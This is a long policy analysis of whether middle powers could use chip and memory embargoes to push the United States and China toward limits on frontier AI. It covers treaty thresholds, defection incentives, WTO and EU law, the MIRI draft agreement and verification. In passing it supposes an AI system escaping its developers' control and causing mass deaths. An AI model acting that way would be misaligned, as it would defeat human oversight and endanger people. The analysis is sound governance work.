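The table gives rough judgements of how soon the main forms of retaliation would hurt, based on the cases above.

| Retaliation | When smaller states would feel it | Main cost to the great power |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off American cloud and AI services | Hours to days | Lost customers and lasting distrust |
| US financial sanctions on companies and officials | Days | Faster search for alternatives to the dollar |
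| Withdrawing American military support | Days in a war, longer in peacetime | Lost bases and a stronger rival |
| Chinese limits on rare earths and cheap parts | Weeks, as stocks run out | Lost sales and new foreign mines and factories |
| American tariffs | Weeks to months | Higher prices and falling shares |
| Denying ASML its light sources | Months | Fewer chips for American companies |

For the first few months the coalition would almost certainly lose more in proportion to its size, partly from the embargo itself. TSMC earns about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers, which is equivalent to roughly a tenth of Taiwan's GDP. American AI developers would still have the chips they already own. Their quickest losses would be on the stock market, as investors realized that the five largest cloud companies could not get much of the equipment they had planned to buy.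 Those losses could frighten an American government, as they may have done in January, or persuade it to end the embargo by whatever means worked fastest.

After a year or two, the balance could shift toward the coalition. By then Europe could have moved its most important records to other computers and carmakers could have found other magnets, while American compute would have stopped growing. But the coalition would have to survive that long. The European Union has a large, diversified economy and could probably endure American and Chinese retaliation for years, but withholding its exports, mainly lithography machines and their parts, would take a year or more to slow AI. Taiwan and South Korea could slow AI within months by withholding processors and memory, but they depend on the United States for their defence and might not hold out even that long.

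## Could such a coalition form and hold together?

The sanctions treaty could formally take effect quite easily, since the European Union and India alone would meet both of its conditions for entry into force. It would be much harder to get the states that make AI chips to join and stay. Each member would bear its own losses while every country shared the benefit of a halt, and the United States and China could reward the first member to leave. In 2026, several of the states the coalition would need most joined an American-led pact on AI supplies.

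### The two thresholds

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and his co-authors set thresholds of 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population because a coalition of that size could put real pressure on the great powers and could form without either of them. The table applies these thresholds using IMF GDP estimates for 2026 and UN population estimates for 2023.

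| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Japan | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Taiwan | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All six | 29.0% | 9.4% |
| All six and India | 32.2% | 27.1% |
| European Union and India only | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands only | 7.1% | 2.7% |

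The EU and its five most likely partners pass the first test comfortably but fail the second by about 860 million people. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put the world economy at $126.3 trillion, slightly below the $128 trillion used in the table, but the lower figure would raise the group's share only to 29.4%.

India could close the population gap by itself. It has about 1.48 billion people, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. Without India, the six would need at least four more large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. None of these makes a vital chip-making input, so they would contribute to a chip embargo mainly by refusing to resell what others withheld. India's record on that is discouraging, since it bought much of the Russian oil that Europe gave up after 2022.

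Neither threshold ensures that the states that control the chokepoints will be members. Under a treaty between them, the EU and India could withhold lithography machines and their optics, but no advanced processors, hardly any memory and little photoresist, so their sanctions would take a year or more to slow frontier AI. Thirteen countries, including India, Britain, Argentina and Singapore, could only just meet both thresholds without controlling any of the main chokepoints. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together cause a severe and lasting chip shortage, but they would not come close to either threshold.

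The treaty could instead take effect only once its members together supply a given share of vital inputs, such as 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. It could also name the states that must ratify it first. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests lists 44 such states. It has never entered into force because nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Naming Taiwan and South Korea would prevent an embargo from starting without these vital suppliers, but it would also let either of them block the treaty.

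Taiwan's status is another difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China objects to treaties that treat it as one. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a "separate customs territory", so drafters could probably find wording that let it join. But negotiating that wording would start a dispute with China before the coalition had imposed any sanctions.

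### Why states would rather let others join

A halt would benefit every country, including those that had sanctioned nobody. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and each state has a reason to let others pay for it. A government thinking only of its own country's interests would stay in the coalition if

Δ × B > c + r

Here Δ is how much the chance of a halt would fall if the country left, and B is how much its government values a halt. c is what the country loses by taking part, including through retaliation, and r is what the great powers offer it to leave.

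Suppose 30 similar states could join, and each member raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point. Each government values a halt at a year of its GDP, taking part costs 4.5% of GDP, and nobody offers rewards for leaving. If all 30 joined, each would gain a net 25.5% of GDP, because a 30% chance of a halt is worth 30% of GDP. But any one of them could save 4.5% of GDP by leaving and would lose only 1%.

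In this example the coalition would shrink to five members. It would shrink no further because four members would gain less than they paid, so if one of the five left, the others would give up too. Each of the five would have a net gain of 0.5% of GDP, while the 25 countries outside would pay nothing and each gain 5%.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found the same pattern when he modelled environmental treaties that no member has a reason to leave. The treaties in his model tended to have few members or to achieve little more than countries would have done without them.

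Chip supply differs from the example because a few states matter far more than the rest. Suppose the chance of a halt would fall from 30% to 10% if Taiwan left. At the same valuation, staying is worth 20% of GDP to Taiwan and costs it 4.5%, so the United States would have to offer it more than the difference, 15.5% of GDP or about $160 billion, to leave. That is less than a quarter of what five American technology companies expect to invest in 2026, and the US government could offer weapons, lower tariffs or access to AI models instead of money.

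The first important supplier to leave could also expect the best offer. If Taiwan left first, South Korea's membership would do less to bring about a halt, so South Korea might leave for a much smaller reward or none. Any supplier that suspected the others of negotiating would want to make its own deal first.

These sums depend heavily on how much governments fear superintelligence. If Taiwan's government valued a halt at ten times its GDP, the United States would have to offer it almost $2 trillion. Fear does less to keep a country in the coalition when its membership makes little difference, because even a terrified government can see that leaving would hardly affect the outcome.

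### Entry clauses and trade bans

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, under which they bind no state until enough have ratified. The 20% thresholds are clauses of this kind. A state whose ratification would bring the treaty into force has a strong reason to join, because the whole treaty depends on its decision.

Such a clause does less to keep members in. If the treaty in the example took effect only once all 30 states had joined, and one then left, the other 29 would each still gain 24.5% of GDP by continuing. The leaver would know that they had little reason to give up. Under general treaty law, a treaty also stays in force if its membership later falls below the number needed to start it, unless its text says otherwise.

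Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that trade restrictions can solve this problem. Its main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them.

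When few countries belong to such a treaty, an outsider loses little if it can't trade with them. As more join, the loss grows until it exceeds the cost of complying, and each remaining outsider then does better by joining. The minimum-participation clause helps members reach that point together. Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol, but it followed the rules so that members would keep trading with it. In 1990, richer members also agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs through a fund, and promised to enlarge it by half if China and India joined. Both did within two years. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

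An AI treaty would start from a much weaker position than the Montreal Protocol. The United States helped lead the Protocol, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that complying would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country complied. Few governments could expect to gain from embargoing American and Chinese AI alone, because they would suffer the retaliation and probably achieve nothing.

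The United States and China would also be outside the AI treaty, at least at first. They produce 42% of the world's GDP, compared with 29% for the six likely members. Mexico, for example, sells about 80% of its exports to the United States. If both sides restricted trade with each other's partners, Mexico would lose far more by joining the coalition than by staying out. Trade restrictions, which helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, could therefore drive countries away from the AI treaty.

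The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar scheme against global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, the only coalitions that were stable without a tariff did very little. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a ton. Full participation was much harder to get at $100 a ton, because complying could cost a country more than the trade it would lose.

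A halt to frontier AI would look far more expensive to the American and Chinese governments than even the higher carbon price. Nordhaus's tariffs also raise revenue for the countries that impose them and can push down the price of imports, so members have little reason to drop them. The companies in a chip coalition, by contrast, would lose their best customers. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could compensate them, but it would have to be enormous, since TSMC's North American sales alone are roughly $100 billion a year.

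### Leicht's objections

Leicht makes the best-developed criticism of the sanctions plan in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He praises the plan for being honest about what countries other than the great powers would have to do to stop superintelligence. But he calls it "an outright impossible sell", because it has no "off-ramps", offers large rewards for defection and would require politically very different countries to act together.

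The lack of a way out matters because governments usually want to be able to back out if a policy goes wrong. Leicht's criticism is less fair to the early stages, since early signatories would have no obligations at first and governments can lift export controls. It is fairer to the later stages, when a government that had agreed to restrict chip exports could find itself committed to a full embargo.

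A critic raised the danger of defection, and one of the plan's authors agreed that the United States could pressure members one at a time. The first version of the plan had not dealt with this, and he suggested very heavy penalties for members that left.

Such penalties would work only if the other members were willing to impose them. If Taiwan resumed chip sales to the United States, the coalition could punish it by withholding Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist. This would be a powerful threat, and carrying it out would prolong the chip shortage. But the Netherlands and Japan would lose another large customer, and they might prefer to leave the coalition too. Heavy penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join.

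The author also replied that the coalition needs leaders who deeply believe in the danger. He thought that superficial motives would be easy to undermine, but that a government would be hard to tempt if it expected superintelligence to leave its country at the mercy of the United States even in the best case. Promises of tariff relief matter little to a state that expects to lose its independence. This is probably the strongest answer to Leicht on defection by the essential suppliers, but it makes the plan depend on a change of belief that has barely begun.

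Leicht also argues that the plan would harm its members' interests. Their governments are short of money, worried about their defence and anxious to keep their standing, so he expects them to distrust anyone who asks them to use their limited leverage for the good of the world. He thinks AI safety campaigners would do better to help these countries defend themselves against criminals who misuse AI and adapt their economies to it. He adds that campaigners make Americans more hostile to any treaty when they publicly propose to constrain the United States from abroad.

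The force of this objection depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If it threatens to kill everyone, preventing it is as much in South Korea's national interest as in anyone's. Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but expects that these countries might try to halt AI anyway if their next few years went badly enough. Countries that were not persuaded by warnings about extinction might therefore join the coalition after mass unemployment or the loss of whole industries. But they might settle for a share of the profits and leave once they got it.

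### Legal obstacles

The EU can cut off trade with another country for foreign policy reasons only if none of its 27 governments votes against it. Governments have used their veto to bargain. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a ban on Russian oil, and Hungary held it up for almost a month, until the other members exempted oil that arrived by pipeline.

The unanimity rule also affects how long sanctions last. The EU has had to renew its main trade and financial sanctions on Russia every six months, which gives every government a new veto twice a year. If each government independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a renewal, the chance that all 27 would agree would be 25% (0.95²⁷). In practice, governments put pressure on one another, and no member has yet ended the Russia sanctions with a veto. But the United States or China would need to persuade only one of the 27 governments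 to block a renewal.

Europe could restrict exports even if one member state vetoed EU sanctions. The Dutch government can refuse export licences for ASML's machines without an EU vote. The EU could also treat wider restrictions as ordinary trade policy, which requires only a qualified majority of governments. Opponents might then ask the EU's Court of Justice to rule that a measure meant to change another country's conduct needs unanimity.

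WTO rules are a smaller obstacle. They generally forbid members from banning exports or treating one member worse than another. The main exception lets a country do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that panels can decide for themselves whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no sufficiently grave emergency.

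A coalition would have to argue that the race to superintelligence is such an emergency, and no panel has considered that argument. It could also rely on the exception for measures necessary to protect human life, which would fit its purpose better. But a panel could then ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

The United States would be badly placed to complain. It has long insisted that each country is the sole judge of its own security interests. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019, so a government that loses a case can usually stop the ruling by appealing. China has a better route because it belongs, with the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain, to a substitute appeal system. But winning there would at most give China permission to retaliate, and China would be unlikely to wait for that before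 retaliating.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The US government is already building its own coalition. In late 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a pact among friendly countries to secure their supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, although France had at first opposed it and the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models earlier that month. Brookings concludes that siding with a US-led framework remains the default for such countries as long as they don't have their own.

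Membership may soon require more loyalty. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as an ultimatum under which countries could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps, and any that joined China's would lose access to the investment opportunities reserved for Pax Silica members.

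China's leader, Xi Jinping, had launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. According to Stanciuc, only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups in mid-August. Neither exists to stop frontier AI. A US government prepared to exclude partners for joining a Chinese organisation would probably react much more harshly to a treaty against its own AI companies. Amadori and his co-authors present signing early as a small burden, but it could therefore harm signatories well before the treaty took effect.

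Smaller states have tried something similar with nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans such weapons completely, and more than 70 have since joined. Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain and Canada stayed away from the negotiations, and the Netherlands took part but cast the only vote against. All six rely on nuclear weapons for their defence, mostly American ones. The treaty imposed no trade sanctions, so joining it would have required much less of them than joining an embargo would.

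Support for cooperation among smaller states has nevertheless grown. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition", and called for middle powers to coordinate against economic coercion. His speech received a standing ovation, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but said this should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

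*Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that by October more governments were coming to see a need to cooperate, and it urges Britain to help. This cooperation falls far short of sanctions. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, and thinks this requires the support of the United States and China. An embargo on both countries would make their support harder to win.

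In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) proposes networks of a few countries that each make something the others need. Such a network could agree on terms faster than a treaty organisation with a fifth of the world's people, and every member would have something to withhold. Liu wants these networks to deter the great powers from bullying members, which is a more modest aim than making those powers give up a technology.

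Some advice to smaller states would split a coalition if they followed it. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help the United States beat China to superintelligence and bargain for safeguards in return. The states with the most leverage over chips could gain the most from such a bargain, so the members the coalition most needs would be tempted to leave. They may also feel too weak to refuse. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman warns that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their position worse.

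A disaster could change these calculations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If an AI system caused mass deaths or escaped its developers' control, many governments would want a halt more at the same time, and each would know that the others had seen the same event. The United States and China might also be more willing to negotiate. But a coalition that waited for a crisis would face developers with far more chips than they have now, and it would still need months to agree on a treaty and stop the exports.

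## What could the coalition demand with the best chance of success?

The coalition would probably do best to demand that the United States and China accept the same limits at the same time, starting with inspections of their data centres. Sanctions are unlikely to win a permanent halt. Narrower terms, such as prompt reports of accidents, would be easier to get but would leave both countries free to build superintelligence.

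### Four possible demands

| Demand | What the great powers give up | How outsiders could see compliance | When sanctions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | All future superintelligence, even a safe kind | Inspectors in data centres and laboratories, with no end date | When inspectors confirm that both have stopped, though the threat remains for good |
| Halt until safety is shown | Years or decades of progress, but not today's models | The same inspectors, plus an agreed test of safety | When inspectors confirm that both have stopped; the halt itself ends later |
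| Equal limits on both | The fastest growth, and perhaps the American lead | Records of chips and large training runs, with visits to check them | When both bring the limits into force |
| Inspection, incident reports or guaranteed access | Some secrecy and some control over exports | Inspectors get in, reports arrive, services stay on | Within months, as each government carries out the terms |

Over the next decade, a permanent halt would protect people no better than a halt that lasts until safety is shown, and it would be harder to accept. Even the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 leaves room for a system that scientists consider safe.

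The trouble with a conditional halt is that somebody has to decide when AI is safe enough. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty proposes such a halt, suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Meeting these conditions could take decades, so an American or Chinese leader might see little difference between a conditional halt and a permanent one.

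Equal limits would let each great power keep up with the other, but the two governments could disagree about what "equal" means. If every training run had the same cap, the United States would lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about their own plan. If both countries instead limited their compute growth to the same yearly percentage, the United States would keep several times as much compute as China, and the Chinese government would probably refuse.

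The United States and China have already accepted some narrow terms without sanctions. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Smaller states could ask to receive the same incident reports. Sanctions have won modest requests like this about half the time, but an embargo would be a very expensive way to make one.

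A demand for guaranteed access to American models would have some support in American business. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions during the June 2026 dispute over access. But access would not slow frontier AI, and demanding it alongside limits would make the coalition easier to split.

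Inspection is the most useful of the narrower terms, because nobody could enforce a halt or a limit without it.

### The fear of falling behind

Neither great power can easily stop while the other continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese developer might catch up in around six months. Companies reason similarly. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

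This fear can make a government continue even if it knows the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse their choice.

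The table below models the problem as a game, with invented figures. Each cell gives the American payoff without sanctions, then with them. The sanctions take 8 points from each country and end only when both stop. China's payoffs mirror the American ones. Winning the race is worth 5 points, after allowing for the danger of losing control.

| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 0 → 0 | −10 → −18 |
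| **United States continues** | 5 → −3 | −4 → −12 |

Without sanctions, the United States does better by continuing, whether or not China stops. It gets 5 instead of 0 if China stops, and −4 instead of −10 if China continues. China faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get −4, although each would get 0 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With sanctions, a country no longer gains by racing alone. If China stops, the United States loses 3 points by continuing and nothing by stopping. But if China continues, the United States should continue too, because it would lose 12 points by continuing and 18 by stopping. Both countries might therefore stop, or both might continue, depending on what each expects of the other. With these figures, the United States should stop only if it thinks the probability that China will stop is more than two thirds.

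Sanctions stop deterring a country once winning is worth more to it than the losses they impose, which here are 8 points. In reality that threshold might be low. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that even losing half its trade in goods would cost either country at most about 5% of its GDP. A government that valued victory more than that would carry on even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. A chip embargo would also make victory slower and less likely, which would reduce the value of racing.

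Leaders' beliefs about the danger could matter far more than sanctions. Suppose victory means gaining 100 points and losing control means losing 1,000. A country racing alone can then expect to gain 45 points if the chance of losing control is 5%, but to lose 10 points if it is 10%. At 10%, it has no reason to race, even without sanctions.

Katzke and Futerman think the great powers are already in that position. They argue that a technology able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it. A race could provoke an attack by the losing side, and winning could give a few people the power to overthrow their own government. Each country would then prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop too. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change a country's choice when its survival is at stake, and that doubt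 applies to sanctions as well. They have more confidence in verification, which gives each country a reason to trust the other without changing the payoffs.

The coalition could also lift sanctions on each country as soon as that country stopped. In the table, the United States would get −10 by stopping while China continued, which is better than the −12 it would get by continuing. So it would stop regardless of what China did. But this works only if the harm from sanctions exceeds the extra harm from falling behind, which is 6 points in the table. A government that expected the winner to dominate it forever would rate that harm much higher.

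### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the fullest account of what compliance could mean. It bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek's R1, a model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would rule out training on a scale that developers have already passed, though they could keep using their existing models.

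To enforce these limits, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

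A cap on training would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. After four years, a training run at the upper limit could match one that used about 80 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and some organisations would have auditors on site.

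The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, has also explained how members would treat countries outside the agreement. Members would give countries that joined access to their supervised computing centres. They would ban AI services from countries that stayed out and block those countries from buying AI chips or the machines to make them. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters.

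All of this assumes that the United States and China lead the agreement. They would be the first members of the council that runs it, find most of the hidden chips, and put most of the pressure on everyone else. Under the sanctions plan, smaller states would lead and put pressure on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A coalition could demand these early steps first.

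### What a coalition could check by itself

Without the great powers, smaller states could adopt MIRI's rules but do only part of the checking. Several make the chips, so they could count the processors and memory stacks they sell, require buyers to report where each one goes, and refuse further orders from any buyer that loses track of its chips. Satellites would help them find new data centres. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need so much construction that no country could reliably keep it secret.

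The coalition could not tell whether the United States or China had stopped training new models, because sales records and satellites do not show what chips are being used for. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and could train new models in data centers whose locations are already public. The coalition also could not interview researchers in San Francisco or Hangzhou without their governments' permission. It could, however, monitor the growth of American compute fairly well, and of Chinese compute less well because China makes some of its own chips.

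The great powers might refuse to admit inspectors even if they did not plan to cheat. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch violations often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence, since a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. That is harder to believe now that developers sell frontier models to millions of customers. Developers would first have to separate training from other work and keep military work out of the buildings that inspectors visit.

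Smaller states might be able to help by providing inspectors. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to welcome the other's inspectors in its data centres, but both might accept engineers from Switzerland or Singapore. They would be less likely to accept engineers from countries that were imposing an embargo on them.

### A believable promise to lift sanctions

A target has a reason to comply only if it expects the sanctions to be lifted in return. Suppose the sanctions in the payoff table stayed in place after both countries had stopped. The United States would get −8 by stopping alongside China and −3 by continuing alone, so it would continue. Even if it trusted China to stop, it would prefer stopping only if it thought the coalition was at least 63% likely to lift the sanctions as promised.

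*Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1992) finds that how much the sender can obtain depends on which side is tougher, and that toughness depends on how patient each side is and how much it suffers. It also finds that milder sanctions can sometimes work better than harsher ones. One likely reason is that milder sanctions often hurt the sender less too, so the target expects them to last. For the coalition, this favours withholding chips and memory while leaving most other trade alone. The members would suffer less, and the great powers would still have other trade to lose. The drawback is that a government could ignore milder sanctions even if it placed less value on winning the AI race.

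Several features that weaken a coalition would make its promise to lift sanctions more believable. Letting sanctions lapse unless every government agrees to renew them, as the European Union does, would reassure the United States and China that sanctions would not continue out of habit. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers would also press their governments to restore sales to their best customers. But members that worry about dependence might want to prolong the embargo to win cheaper AI services or lower tariffs. The treaty could guard against this by naming a single demand and requiring members to resume sales by a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days after inspectors confirm compliance.

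The coalition could partially lift its sanctions by selling new chips only to data centres that admit inspectors. The United States and China would get the hardware they wanted, and the coalition could stop deliveries again if either expelled the inspectors. The rule would not cover chips the two countries already own.

### Support inside the great powers

A government can concede more easily when its own citizens want the same thing, because it can present the concession as its own policy. In the United States, support for slowing AI is unusually strong among the people who build it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked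 Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, which is less than asking it to slow development now.

Company leaders have gone further since then. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. But the companies want everyone to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July statement thought competition made it impossible for any lab to slow down alone.

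By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026). Some thought the companies should stop training new models, while others thought researchers could solve the problem. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, most of whose names are not public, so her account is better evidence that such fears exist than of how common they are. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

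The American public is also worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

How strictly Americans want to limit AI depends on the question they are asked. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 82% of likely voters surveyed said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that it was controllable. But the institute campaigns for AI safety, and few people would disagree with a statement worded like that. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so a demand for limits would fit public opinion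 better than a demand for a halt.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But in an April poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Sanctions that applied equally to China would at least address the president's objection, unlike a purely American law.

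In China, public pressure is less likely to help. A Fudan University centre has analysed Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause and noted that both the United States and China would need to take part, but academic interest doesn't imply official support. Sanctions can also weaken a government's domestic opponents. Oechslin (2013) models autocracies that respond to sanctions by cutting public services, which leaves potential challengers with fewer resources. His model concerns sanctions meant to change a regime, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to cut services over AI policy alone.

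Foreign pressure could also discredit the Americans who agree with it. Leicht warns that campaigners already make a treaty less popular when they talk of constraining the United States from abroad. Once an embargo began, Americans who supported a slowdown would risk looking like allies of the countries hurting American industry, and some might oppose the embargo to prove their loyalty. Republican supporters would probably be the hardest to keep. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%), but six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Republicans who oppose coordinating with allies would object far more to giving in to their demands.

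The coalition could reduce this risk by threatening sanctions privately before imposing any, since threats are somewhat more likely to work than sanctions themselves, and by basing its demands on American proposals. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a joint framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A president could adopt limits based on such a framework without appearing to take orders from the coalition. The coalition would still need to specify the limits, because "pacing" could mean many different policies, as the think tank IFP points out. If the coalition asked only for pacing, both governments could agree and change very little.
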